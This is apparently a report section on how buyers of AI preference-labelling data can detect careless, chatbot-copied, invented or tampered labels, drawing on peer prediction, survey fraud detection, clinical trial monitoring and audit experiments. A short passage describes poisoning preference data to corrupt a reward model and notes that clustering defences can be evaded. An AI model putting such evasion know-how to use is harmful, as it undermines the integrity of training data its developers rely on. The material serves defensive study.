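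Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between labellers, corrected for chance. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of labellers and with graded answers, even when each person has labelled only some of the pairs.

A low score doesn't have to mean poor work. If the answers are in random order, two labellers with effort levels η₁ and η₂ and similar tastes have an average kappa of

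κ = c̄ × η₁ × η₂

where c̄ is the kappa that two fully careful people would have. A kappa of 0.28 can come from two people who each guess on a fifth of the pairs, when 83% of careful people share a preference. It can also come from two fully careful people on slightly closer pairs, where 76% do.

Differences in taste lower the score too. If one careful labeller always prefers brief answers and another always prefers detailed ones, their kappa is −1 on pairs that offer that choice. In a 2025 talk, *The Limits of Preferences*, Pyatkin argued that labellers often disagree because they hold different views.

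Agreement is more useful for comparing people who label the same kind of pairs. If three people label every pair, someone who produces 1,000 labels gets 2,000 comparisons with peers. An expert needed about 950 comparisons to tell a careful labeller from one with η = 0.8. Peers are less reliable than an expert, but the buyer has already paid for their labels. However, if all the labellers become less careful together, comparing them won't single anyone out.

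### Estimating who is right

Counting how often a labeller's answers match those of peers gives a careless peer's label as much weight as a careful one's. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to avoid this. They wanted to estimate how often each observer made mistakes in patient records when nobody knew the true answer. Their method estimates the true answers, uses them to estimate each person's error rate, uses the error rates to improve the estimated answers, and repeats.

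Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal label ten pairs, and either answer is equally likely to be right. The method can start by treating the majority's choice as true. Ana then counts as right on nine pairs, and Ben and Cal on seven each. The method next uses these rates to calculate how likely each majority choice is to be right.

| Who chose the same answer | Number of pairs | Chance that this answer is right |
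|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 98% |
| Ana and Ben | 3 | 90% |
| Ana and Cal | 3 | 90% |
| Ben and Cal | 1 | 38% |

On the last pair, Ben and Cal outvote Ana. The probability of these votes is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.049, if Ben and Cal are right, and 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.081, if Ana is right. Ana's answer is therefore now more likely. With the new probabilities, Ana's estimated accuracy stays at 90%, while Ben's and Cal's each fall to 63%.

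If the rounds continue, the method eventually treats Ana as always right, but ten pairs are far too few to support that conclusion. The full version also estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it can detect a labeller who is reliable when the first answer is better but not when the second is.

All this assumes that each item has one true answer. That is reasonable for the examples in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, in which anaesthetists rate patients' health and dentists examine teeth. In preference data, the method treats the majority's taste as the truth. If six labellers like brief answers and four like detailed ones, the four will look wrong on every pair that offers this choice. If a fifth of the pairs are like this and the rest are clear, the method gives the four careful labellers an accuracy of 80%, the same as someone who guesses on 40% of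 the pairs.

### Paying people to agree

A buyer can also pay labellers for matching their peers, in the hope that careful reading is the easiest way to match. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) explains why a plain bonus for agreement is a poor incentive. Someone who recognises an Iberian lynx in a photo is more likely to get the bonus by writing "lynx", because a peer is unlikely to know the exact species. With preference pairs, labellers could all pick the first answer every time and collect the full bonus without reading anything.

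Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the first peer prediction scheme in 2005. It pays people according to how well their answer predicts someone else's. The buyer must know in advance how common each opinion is and how strongly one person's opinion predicts another's. Even then, people who all give the same answer can earn at least as much as people who answer honestly.

In 2013, Dasgupta and Ghosh found a way to reward labellers for agreeing with each other without rewarding agreement that comes from habit or luck. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) explains and extends their method. A labeller gains a point for matching a peer on the same item, and loses a point if their label on a second item matches the peer's label on a third. Labels on unrelated items can only match through habit or luck, so the penalty cancels the agreement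 that those produce.

For example, suppose two careful people both prefer the first answer on 40% of pairs, both prefer the second on 30%, and disagree on the other 30%, with each preferring the first answer in half of those disagreements. Each then picks the first answer 55% of the time.

| What the two people do | Match on the same pair | Match on unrelated pairs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
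| Both judge carefully | 70% | 50.5% | 0.195 |
| Both always pick the first answer | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One judges carefully, the other flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The average score equals the numerator of the kappa formula, which is observed agreement minus chance agreement. If careful reading costs a labeller $1 a pair, each point must be worth at least $5.13 to cover it. At $5.13 a point, a careful labeller would earn about $100 on average over 100 pairs, but the total would typically vary by about $35 either way by chance.

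A single bonus for reaching a pass mark may also fail to reward honesty, because the usual proofs show only that honesty gives the highest average score. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) finds that no existing scheme naturally guarantees that honesty also gives the best chance of reaching a particular mark, unless strong assumptions hold. It proposes one that does for questions with two possible answers.

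Graded answers need a further change, because "better" and "much better" are close but don't match. Shnayder and colleagues' correlated agreement scheme calculates, for each combination of answers i and j,

Δ(i, j) = P(one person says i and the other says j on the same item) − P(i) × P(j)

If Δ is positive, the two answers occur together more often than they would by chance, and the scheme counts them as a match. In the example above, Δ for two votes for the first answer is 0.40 − 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.10. Researchers still build on the scheme. For example, *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) applies it to federated learning, where many participants train a model together without pooling their data.

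These schemes also assume that the items are interchangeable, but comparisons of several answers to one prompt are related. If people prefer A to B and B to C, they will probably prefer A to C. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this relationship to score labellers. A labeller who picks A over B gains a point if one peer picks C over B, and loses a point if another picks C over A. If A, C and B have reward scores of 1, 0.5 and 0, the Bradley–Terry formula gives C a 62% chance of beating B and a 38% chance of beating A. Picking A then gains 0.24 points on average, and picking B loses 0.24. The scheme needs at least three answers to every prompt.

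In *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* (2025), Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan set out to design a scheme specifically for preference labels. They model both the effort and the honesty of a labeller, and define three properties that a good scheme should have. Uninformed Equilibrium Incompatibility concerns groups that settle on answers without judging the pairs. ω-Bayes-Nash Incentive Compatibility concerns whether honesty is the best response to honest peers, and Effort Competitiveness concerns whether effort is rewarded. They "hope to prove" that their scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, can satisfy all three, but the paper does not prove it.

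Most peer prediction schemes assume that labellers care only about their pay, which leaves out those who would tamper with the data to influence the model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes newer work on such labellers. It reports a trade-off between making honesty their best strategy and getting a good final model.

### Do people respond as the theory predicts?

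The first controlled experiment, *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), went badly. Nearly 2,000 people on MTurk played a Halloween game in which each player secretly received either M&M's or gummy bears and told a clown which it was. The clown couldn't check, so he paid players by comparing their claims.

Under one payment rule for groups of three, honest players would average $0.91 a round, but players who all claimed M&M's got $1.50 each. By the end of 20 rounds, about 46% of groups had settled on claiming M&M's every time, and very few had settled on honesty. Two rules for groups of four made it unprofitable for everyone to give the same answer. Players mostly stopped coordinating under these rules, but no group settled on honesty. When the researchers paid a fixed $0.90 instead, two thirds of players told the truth in every round.

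Lehmann points out that the game made cheating unusually easy, since players had many rounds to learn to coordinate. Honesty also took no effort, which favoured fixed pay. Fixed pay would probably do worse in preference labelling, where honesty takes effort. But labellers who meet in private chat groups can coordinate more easily than these players, who could only see one another's past claims.

Faltings, Pu and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, got better results from a task that required work. They asked people to count the cameras, phones and binoculars in a photo of a crowd, where the right answer was 34. Telling people that such images contained 60 on average raised the mean error from about 1.1 to 5.6. The researchers then tried a bonus for matching a peer that was larger for rarer answers:

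bonus = c / (share of earlier answers that were the same)

The buyer sets the constant c. The bonus corrected the bias and raised accuracy by up to 80%. In labelling, if the longer answer usually gets 70% of the votes, a match on the shorter one would pay 2.3 times as much as a match on the longer one. This would reward labellers for noticing when the shorter answer is better, but a group could exploit it by always choosing the shorter one.

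Lehmann also describes an experiment in which people had to identify one of two boxes of marbles and could do an unpaid chore to get a clue. They did more chores when their pay depended on their peers' answers than when it was fixed, but fewer than when it depended on giving the right answer. After reviewing more than 25 schemes, Lehmann calls the evidence for them "limited and generally weak" and does not yet recommend them. Most of the schemes are so complicated that people can't tell how their answers affect their pay. Simply telling people that they will earn the most money by being honest reliably improves their answers, but the claim may be false, and people who discover this may stop trusting the buyer.

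### When labellers agree too well

The penalty for matching on unrelated items removes the reward for always picking the first answer, but not for always picking the longer one. Labellers who always pick the longer answer match on every pair they share. If the longer answer comes first half the time, they match on only half of unrelated pairs, so their average score is 0.50. Two careful labellers who agree on 72% of shared pairs score only 0.22.

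A lone labeller who takes this shortcut still does worse than a careful one. In the earlier example, where most people prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs, such a labeller agrees with careful people 63% of the time. But once about 19% of the labellers choose by length, they earn more that way than by judging carefully, even before counting the time saved, so careful labellers have a reason to do the same.

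*Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that if all workers can easily see some signal, such as an essay's length, no payment scheme that relies only on their reports can guarantee that honest answers earn the most. The exception is when the buyer already knows the statistics of honest answers. The paper recommends that trusted evaluators judge a random fraction of the items. The buyer then pays workers for agreeing with the evaluators on those items and a fixed amount for the rest. This gives a stronger incentive than the peer prediction schemes studied and needs fewer trusted judgements, so peer comparisons are a poor replacement for gold questions.

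A shared chatbot is a more dangerous signal than length because its choices are often good. In *TaP*, people agreed with language models about as often as with one another. On pairs like those, a labeller who copies a chatbot loses little when the peer is careful and gains when the peer is copying too. Dawid and Skene's method can't solve this, because if three of five labellers copy identical answers from one chatbot, they always form the majority and the method rates them as perfect.

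Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, correct for this by having the buyer ask a chatbot to label the pairs too, then compare labellers only within groups of pairs on which the chatbot gave the same answer. Suppose the chatbot picks the majority's favourite on 80% of pairs, and 83% of careful people share the majority's view on each pair. Where the chatbot chose the first answer, two careful people match 72% of the time when they label the same pair and 58% of the time when their answers to different pairs are compared, so they still score the difference, 0.14. Two people who copied the chatbot's choices both chose the first answer on every pair in that group, so they match 100% of the time in both comparisons and score zero.

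The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, replacing some of the real labellers with simulated cheats. Up to 20% of labellers copied GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows how often a randomly chosen real labeller outscored a randomly chosen cheat. Guessing would give 50%.

| Method | Average | Worst tenth of trials, at or below |
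|---|---|---|
| Plain agreement | 65% | 40% |
| Dawid and Skene | 68% | 41% |
| Correlated agreement | 70% | 43% |
| Comparison within groups | 85% | 77% |

The older methods sometimes ranked cheats above real labellers. The new method was much more robust, and it usually beat ordinary correlated agreement even when the buyer's chatbot labelled only half the pairs. But these results depend on the buyer using the same model as the cheats. When the models differed, the copied labels often stayed clearly correlated with human labels, so a buyer would have to try several popular chatbots.

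The method also doesn't reliably catch people who form their own judgement and then mix it with the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues think detecting such mixtures may require many checks against trusted answers. Newer models may be harder to tell apart from people than the models tested, if their choices are closer to human preferences.

The same approach should work for any shortcut the buyer can guess. For example, if the buyer groups the pairs by whether the longer answer comes first, labellers who always choose the longer answer will score zero.

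### Sending the same pairs to rival vendors

Comparing whole vendors averages out much of the luck and personal taste that make individuals hard to judge. With only two vendors, low agreement doesn't show which one is worse. A third vendor, Z, lets the buyer compare X with Y. If κ_XZ is the kappa between X's labels and Z's, and the vendors' labellers have similar tastes, then

η_X / η_Y = κ_XZ / κ_YZ

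Suppose X's labellers are fully careful and those at Y and Z guess on a fifth of pairs. On pairs with an 83% majority, X agrees with each of the others 67% of the time, and Y and Z agree with each other 64% of the time. The kappas are 0.35 and 0.28, and their ratio gives X an effort level 1.25 times Y's. Detecting this difference at the usual error rates takes about 2,300 shared pairs. At $10 a label, the two extra sets of labels cost $46,000, though the buyer can also train on them.

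The formula gives only the ratio between the vendors' effort levels. If all three let effort fall to 0.8, they look equally good, and the buyer may conclude that the responses in each pair were close.

The comparison can be misleading when vendors share workers. Someone who labels for two vendors may get the same pair from both and will usually give the same answer. Suppose the labellers at all three vendors are fully careful, but on 20% of the pairs the same person labels for both X and Y and matches their own earlier choice 95% of the time. Agreement between X and Y rises from 72% to 76%, and the formula then puts Z's effort at 82% of X's and Y's.

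Shared chatbots can have the same effect. Suppose X and Y each independently take half their labels from chatbots, so that both labels come from a chatbot on a quarter of the pairs. If the chatbots agree with each other 90% of the time, and agree with careful people as often as careful people agree with one another, X and Y again agree on about 76% of pairs. Z then looks the least careful, although it is the only vendor that supplied what the buyer paid for.

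A buyer can require vendors to disclose which labellers also work for a rival, but rented accounts would hide some of the overlap. It can compare vendors within groups of pairs on which its own chatbot agrees, as Zhang and colleagues do with individual labellers. Or it can replace Z with its own trusted labellers, which also shows how careful X and Y are in absolute terms. But at ten minutes a pair, one person would need almost ten weeks to label 2,300 pairs.

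## How can invented, machine-made or tampered labels be found?

To find out whether a person made the labels, a buyer needs evidence about how the work was done, such as how long each pair took, what the labeller pasted and which internet connection they used. Comparing the labels can't show this. Survey firms and drug companies use similar evidence to catch staff who invent data. In tests on known fraud, their methods found the culprits but also flagged some honest people, so a buyer should investigate a flag before acting on it. These methods work less well on labellers who only ask a chatbot whether to click A or B, and they miss most careful tampering.

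### Interviewers who invent answers

An interviewer hired to visit people and record their answers can skip the visit and fill in the questionnaire alone, and the survey firm receives a file that looks like any other. The usual check is a re-interview, or back-check, in which someone else contacts the respondent and asks whether the interview took place and covered the right questions. *Falsification in Surveys* (DeMatteis, Young and colleagues, 2020) reports that firms typically recontact 5% to 15% of the sample. In US Census Bureau surveys from 1982 to 1987, re-interviews confirmed 83% of suspected falsifications, and between 0.4% and 6.5% of the work was false, depending on the survey.

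Those figures leave out cases that nobody suspected. If a firm rechecks a random 5% of interviews, an interviewer who invents ten has about a 40% chance of having at least one rechecked. Even then, the respondent may wrongly say that the interview took place. In a 1969 test, 14 of 100 people who had not been interviewed said they had been. Other respondents forget real interviews, which casts suspicion on honest interviewers.

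Survey firms catch many more falsifiers when they choose whom to recheck instead of rechecking at random. DeMatteis and colleagues describe a comparison in which random re-interviews exposed one falsifier in 1,706 cases. Re-interviews aimed at interviewers with odd records, such as many homes reported vacant or many cases finished at the last minute, exposed ten in 1,737. A buyer of labels has no respondent to phone, but it can reserve expert re-labelling and extra gold questions for labellers whose records look odd.

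Schwanhäuser, Sakshaug and Kosyakova (2022), in *How to Catch a Falsifier*, tested this kind of screening on a German survey of refugees. Three of its 98 interviewers had invented interviews, and one of them accounted for 289. The researchers calculated 32 warning signs for each interviewer, including short interviews, missing phone numbers and too many middling answers. They put the signs on a common scale and added them up:

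score = Σ (interviewer's value − average value) / standard deviation

A cut-off two standard deviations above the average score flagged all three falsifiers, along with two honest interviewers who had each done fewer than five interviews. A cut-off of 2.25 standard deviations missed two of the three falsifiers, including the one with 289 interviews. Measures of interview time were among the strongest signs of falsification.

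The method wrongly flagged 2.1% of the honest interviewers. At that rate, a buyer with 6,400 honest labellers would wrongly flag about 134 of them. The number could be higher in a workforce like NVIDIA's, where most people supplied so few labels that a few unusual pairs could distort their scores.

### The dispute over near-duplicates

A survey firm can also copy real interviews and change a few answers. To detect this, Kuriakose and Robbins (2015), in *Don't Get Duped*, proposed a test that finds, for each respondent, the other respondent with the most similar answers. If more than 5% of respondents match someone else on over 85% of the questions, the test flags the survey as probably falsified. Nearly one in five of the international surveys they examined failed.

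They based the 85% limit partly on simulated surveys with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions. In 100,000 simulations, no two respondents matched on more than 85% of the answers. Simmons, Mercer and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, which runs international surveys itself, objected in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (2016) that the simulation made "yes" and "no" equally likely on every question. When they made one answer more popular on some questions, 15% of respondents in the typical simulated survey had a near-duplicate with 60 questions, and 91% did with 20 questions, although nobody had copied anything.

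Real surveys produced similar false alarms. In four American telephone surveys that Pew had no reason to doubt, between 12% and 39% of respondents had a near-duplicate. Near-duplicates were most common among people with shared beliefs. In a survey about religion, 39% of Mormons had a near-duplicate among other Mormons, compared with 1% of Jews among other Jews.

Robbins answered critics in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016), describing the method as a way to detect "potential fraud". That weaker claim has held up better. Cohen and Warner (2020) compared quality checks on a large survey of the Americas and found that a small set of them detected most of what the full set did. Checking for near-duplicates ranked among the ten most effective of 141 tests, according to a post by Robbins collected by Altmetric, which tracks mentions of research.

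In labelling, near-duplicate sets of labels could expose one person with several accounts, or a vendor that sells one judgement three times. But the 85% limit would be just as unreliable. Two honest labellers have about a 1 in 1,600 chance of matching on more than 85 of 100 pairs where 83% of careful people share a preference, but about a 95% chance on easier pairs where 95% do. A buyer should therefore look for matches on pairs where the choice is close, and set the limit from how often trusted people match on them.

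### A known fraud in a clinical trial

Drug trials often take place at dozens of hospitals, and the company running the trial can't watch them all. Central statistical monitoring compares each hospital's data with the data from the rest. American and European regulators recommend it, according to *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, a review of the field.

de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2021), in *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring*, tried the method on a stroke trial from the 1990s. One of its 60 centres had enrolled 438 patients, most of whom were real but never received the trial's drugs. The analyst, who didn't know which centre was guilty, ran 838 statistical tests on each one and combined the results into a single score.

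Five centres stood out, and the fraudulent one ranked second. Its patients' blood pressure and laboratory results varied too little, and it had reported no minor side effects. The top-ranked centre was honest but had older and sicker patients. The other three had much weaker scores and may have had nothing wrong with them, since the cut-off would flag about three of 60 honest centres by chance.

The software could have flagged the fraudulent centre after a quarter of its data had arrived, about 13 months before the trial's own team began a detailed statistical review. The test was favourable because the researchers used cleaned data years later and most of them work for the company that sells the software. But van den Bor, Vaessen and colleagues also found the centre with a simpler method, described in *A computationally simple central monitoring procedure, effectively applied to empirical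 trial data*. *Central statistical monitoring* (2013) describes risk scores tested on another trial, with nine fraudulent centres and 100 others. A randomly chosen fraudulent centre scored higher than a randomly chosen honest one at least 90% of the time, though nobody had yet tried the scores on a second fraud.

Blood samples eventually proved the fraud in the stroke trial, because their drug levels were impossible at the prescribed doses. A buyer of labels rarely has such proof. The method also depends on most of the data being sound, and de Viron and colleagues warn that it may fail if a similar fault affects more than 20% of the data. It would suit a buyer looking for one bad recruitment channel among many, but not a buyer whose labellers have all started using the same chatbot.

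### Watching how a labeller works

Labelling software can record much more than an interviewer's paperwork does. Each record helps with particular faults, and each has innocent explanations.

| Record | Fault it may reveal | Honest behaviour that looks similar |
|---|---|---|
| Time per pair | Clicking without reading | An expert deciding an easy pair quickly |
| Keystrokes and pasted text | Reasons written by a chatbot | Drafting in another program, dictation |
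| Copied answers, switches to other windows | Asking a chatbot which answer is better | Looking up a fact |
| Device, connection and location | Rented accounts, one person with several accounts | Housemates, shared offices, travel |
| Repeated identity checks | Someone else using the account | A poor camera, a changed appearance |
| Similar wording in written reasons | Copying, chatbot use | Stock phrases from the instructions |
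| A sudden change in speed or choices | A new user of the account, a labeller who has given up | A new subject, new instructions, illness |

Completion times can help catch people who rush, but they are a poor way to detect chatbot use. In the survey about drones, the people Xu and Malkin suspected of using a chatbot took a median of ten minutes, compared with six for everyone else. The difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that chatbot users finish suspiciously fast. People could also easily get around a minimum time per pair by waiting, and the rule would delay quick, careful people.

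Keystrokes give stronger evidence, since a labeller who enters 80 words with ten key presses must have pasted or dictated them. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (2026) describes three studies on Prolific with 928 participants. Software flagged people who pasted text or typed too little for the length of their answers, and the researchers compared each flagged answer with its keystrokes by hand. They concluded that about 9% had used AI or otherwise outsourced their answers. These people were more than twice as likely as others to share a location with another participant, which may mean some used several accounts.

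A rule that flags any copying or pasting would be far too broad. Xu and Malkin recorded at least one copy or paste in 31% of responses, so their rule flagged only people who both copied the survey's text and pasted at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted something for every written question. It flagged about 90% of the MTurk workers who later admitted using AI. Neither study knew for certain who had used a chatbot, so neither could measure how many honest people it flagged. Counting window switches worked worse, producing many false positives and many false negatives.

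Location data can reveal groups of linked accounts. About 41% of Xu and Malkin's ordinary MTurk group had closely related internet addresses, compared with none on Prolific. But such checks don't always agree. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) describes three checks on the same group of about 1,800 American participants. Prolific's authenticity check identified no bots, a reCAPTCHA score flagged 15 participants, and a VPN check flagged one. The authenticity check gave no verdict on 2.8% of participants, so some of the 15 may have been bots it couldn't assess, or all 15 may have been people.

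Checking identity at random times would make renting out an account riskier than checking only once at sign-up, although the owner could still pass the check and hand the account back to the renter. These checks also require labellers to send more photographs or documents to a company that may lose them, as the breach at Mercor showed.

When labellers give written reasons for their choices, very similar reasons can be a sign that they used a chatbot. Xu and Malkin scored how similar answers were in meaning and found an average of 0.54 among suspected chatbot users and 0.35 among others. This check would probably work less well on preference labellers, because honest people comparing the same two responses will often make the same point.

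Survey firms detect sudden changes with control charts, which compare an interviewer's latest figures with a past average. A common rule flags any figure more than three standard deviations from that average. If the figures follow a bell curve, this should happen by chance about 0.27% of the time. A buyer that checks 500 labellers every week for six weeks should therefore expect about eight false alarms for each measure it tracks. The charts can still be useful because people's behaviour can change during a project. Two of the three German falsifiers began inventing whole interviews only in the second half of the survey.

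This monitoring can make honest labellers feel watched, and it can record private material if it captures everything they type. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* recommends logging only whether someone typed or pasted. Labellers who fear a timer may also stop looking up facts that the buyer wants them to check.

### Programs that work alone

An AI agent can now open, read and click through a labelling page without a person. *FP-Agent* (2026) compared seven such agents with human volunteers. Typing, scrolling and mouse movements reliably distinguished agents from people, while browser details alone were a poor way to tell them apart.

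Prolific's own check did even better, identifying all 125 surveys that AI agents had completed and wrongly flagging none of the 124 that people had, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* Prolific paid for that study and has not given outside researchers access to the tool. With only 124 people tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, which would mean wrongly flagging about 150 people in a workforce of 6,400.

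Buyers can also use moving images to check that a labeller is a person. *Dynamic Optical Test for Bot Identification (DOT-BI)* (2025) hid a number in a pattern so that people can read it only while the pattern moves. Of 182 people, 99.5% read it correctly, while none of the AI models tested could. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a different video check that 98% of people on Prolific and 17% of AI agents passed. Newer models may do better, and visual tests exclude labellers who can't see well. A person could also pass the test and then consult a chatbot.

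### Detectors of AI-written text

The best evidence on how often people consult chatbots comes from their chat histories. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with the times of 712,930 submissions the workers had made since December 2022 (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on at least one study, but they had used it for only 1% of the submissions, and 21 workers made 64% of the assisted submissions.

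The true rate may be higher, since most of the workers also used other AI services that the study couldn't track. But everyone in the sample used ChatGPT at least weekly, which may have raised the rate. Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a known payment decision and instructions that visibly banned AI. So workers who obeyed the ban would have been paid no better than those who broke it.

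When cheating is rare, even a good detector produces many false positives. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI-written reasons and wrongly flags 1% of human-written ones. Among 10,000 reasons, of which 100 are AI-written, it would flag 90 of those and 99 that people wrote, so more than half of its flags would be wrong.

Adding up each labeller's flags helps. Over 200 reasons, an honest labeller would collect about two flags, while one who used a chatbot for half the reasons would collect about 91. But mistaken flags may not be spread evenly across labellers. Someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's could collect dozens without ever using a chatbot.

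Those error rates are hypothetical, and current ones are hard to establish. An older study, *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, found that people could tell whether a human or an AI had written a text 76% of the time. It called automatic detectors "completely unusable". More recently, the detector Pangram classified all 456 comments in *Generative Gap Filling* as human-written. Nobody had mixed in known AI-written comments as a test, so the participants may have been honest or the detector may have missed AI text.

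A buyer can measure a detector's errors by running it on reasons that trusted people wrote under supervision and on reasons written by several current chatbots, some of them asked to sound casual. The buyer would need to repeat the test as new models appear. Without such a test, dismissing people because a detector flagged their work is hard to defend, yet penalties are common. Of the 44 researchers in Velutharambath and colleagues' survey who had noticed chatbot answers, 17 rejected the work and 17 blocked the worker.

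Even better AI-text detectors couldn't check a bare choice, because it contains no text to analyze. Prolific's detector for AI help covers only open-ended questions. This leaves a large gap, because more than half of the AI-assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or exact answers.

Behavioural records can't reliably show whether a labeller asked a chatbot to choose between two answers. Copying the answers into the chatbot leaves a trace, but the labeller enters the choice with a click, so there is no pasted reply to confirm the suspicion. A labeller can also avoid copying by photographing the screen with a phone.

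A few workers made most of the AI-assisted submissions, so a buyer has a better chance of finding them by checking individual workers. Removing the 21 workers who used AI most would have cut the share of AI-assisted submissions from 1% to 0.4%. A buyer could look closely at people who match a popular chatbot's choices much more often than trusted labellers do. This would also flag honest people who share the chatbot's tastes, so the buyer could ask those flagged to judge a few pairs on a live call.

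### Looking for tampered labels

Television ratings offer a close precedent for tampering with labels. DeMatteis and colleagues describe an Indian panel in which electronic meters recorded what households watched. Channels with more viewers could charge more for advertising, and outsiders contacted or threatened interviewers to get them to persuade households to leave a certain channel on. The firm modelled how much each household watched the suspect channel, allowing for differences between households and between interviewers. A few interviewers stood out, and an investigation confirmed that their households' data were bad.

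Unlike the firm, which knew which channel to look at, a buyer usually won't know which subject a tamperer cares about. The buyer can search many subjects, but this works only if each labeller has judged enough pairs on each one. Suppose 500 people each judge 20 pairs about each of 50 companies, and honest people choose the answer kinder to the company half the time. Someone who always favours one company would choose the kinder answer in all 20 pairs about it. The chance that any honest person would do this by luck for any company is only about 2%, even across all 25,000 combinations of labeller and company.

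If the tamperer instead spreads 200 altered pairs over 40 accounts, each account needs only five. With 500 labellers, 200 companies and five pairs per labeller on each company, about 3,100 honest combinations of labeller and company would look just as one-sided by chance. Some honest labellers also strongly like or dislike a company, and would look like tamperers even with 20 pairs.

Published defences against tampered training data look for unusual clusters in a model's internal representations of the examples. Researchers developed the best-known ones in the late 2010s for image classifiers. The developer trains a model on the suspect data and records how it represents each example. Tampered examples that share a hidden cue may form a small group apart from others with the same label, and the developer can then remove them. These defences worked well in their first tests, but researchers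 later designed tampered examples that blend in with ordinary ones and avoid detection.

Bad labels are harder to find in preference data than in image data, because careful people disagree about many pairs of answers. A cluster of labels might also have an innocent cause, such as one confusing prompt or a group of labellers with a shared taste. A few hundred altered pairs can be enough to corrupt a reward model, so a defence that removes most of them may still leave enough to do harm. Clustering is most useful for choosing which labels an expert should read.

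### What a signed record proves

Digital signatures can reveal whether someone, such as an intruder or a vendor's employee, edited the file after an honest labeller finished. When a labeller submits a choice, the software combines the pair, the label, the time and an account code into one record. It calculates a hash, a short string that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one character in the record. It then signs the hash with a secret key, and the buyer checks the signature on delivery with a matching public key.

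If each record also contains the hash of the previous one, deleting a record leaves the next one with a hash that doesn't match the record before it. An intruder who steals the secret key could still rewrite the labels and sign them again. The buyer can detect this by collecting the hashes every day and checking the final file against them.

A valid signature shows only that somebody with access to the key signed the label the buyer received. It doesn't show how the labeller made the choice. Guesses, chatbot answers, deliberately false labels and work from rented accounts can all have valid signatures. A vendor that controls the keys can even invent labellers and sign their work.

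Signed records can protect labellers too. If a reviewer changes someone's label and the buyer later finds the new label wrong, the original record shows who was responsible. But a signature also permanently ties a person to every opinion they gave, including opinions on politics or religion. Replacing names with codes, and not giving the buyer the list that matches codes to names, reduces that risk.

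## What do supplier audits in other industries catch and miss?

Companies in many industries pay auditors to check suppliers they can't watch themselves. Usually the supplier picks and pays the auditor, and in the best experiment on this, that arrangement led auditors to pass many suppliers that should have failed. Changing who chose and paid the auditors, and checking their work, cut these false passes by about 80%. But even an honest auditor can miss problems that a supplier hides for a day. The audits behind the certificates that labelling vendors commonly show buyers also don't test label quality.

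### An experiment with 473 factories

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that put 233 plants under new audit rules and left 240 under the old ones.

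Under the old rules, plants paid about $480 for an audit. The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about $800, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The state could revoke dishonest auditors' licences, and no audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, but neither rule prevented false reports.

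Under the reform, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat fee of about $900 from a common pool. Engineers from independent colleges then made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later. In the second year, auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned $1,050 per audit, and the least accurate earned $700.

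The colleges also back-checked some plants under the old rules, which showed how honestly the ordinary auditors reported. In the table, "just below the limit" means 75% to 100% of the legal limit.

| Measure | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| False passes, as a share of all readings | 29% | about 5% |
| Auditors' dust readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check dust readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

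Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the dust limit, but the back-checks found 59% of them over it. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit at a plant under the new rules. A buyer of labels may therefore gain little from insisting on a more reputable auditor if the vendor still hires the auditor.

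Pollution fell by about 0.21 standard deviations at the plants under the new rules, almost entirely because of a drop in water pollution. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the researchers cap the highest 1% of readings. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, probably because they were the most likely to face severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in under 10% where it exceeded the limit by less than half.

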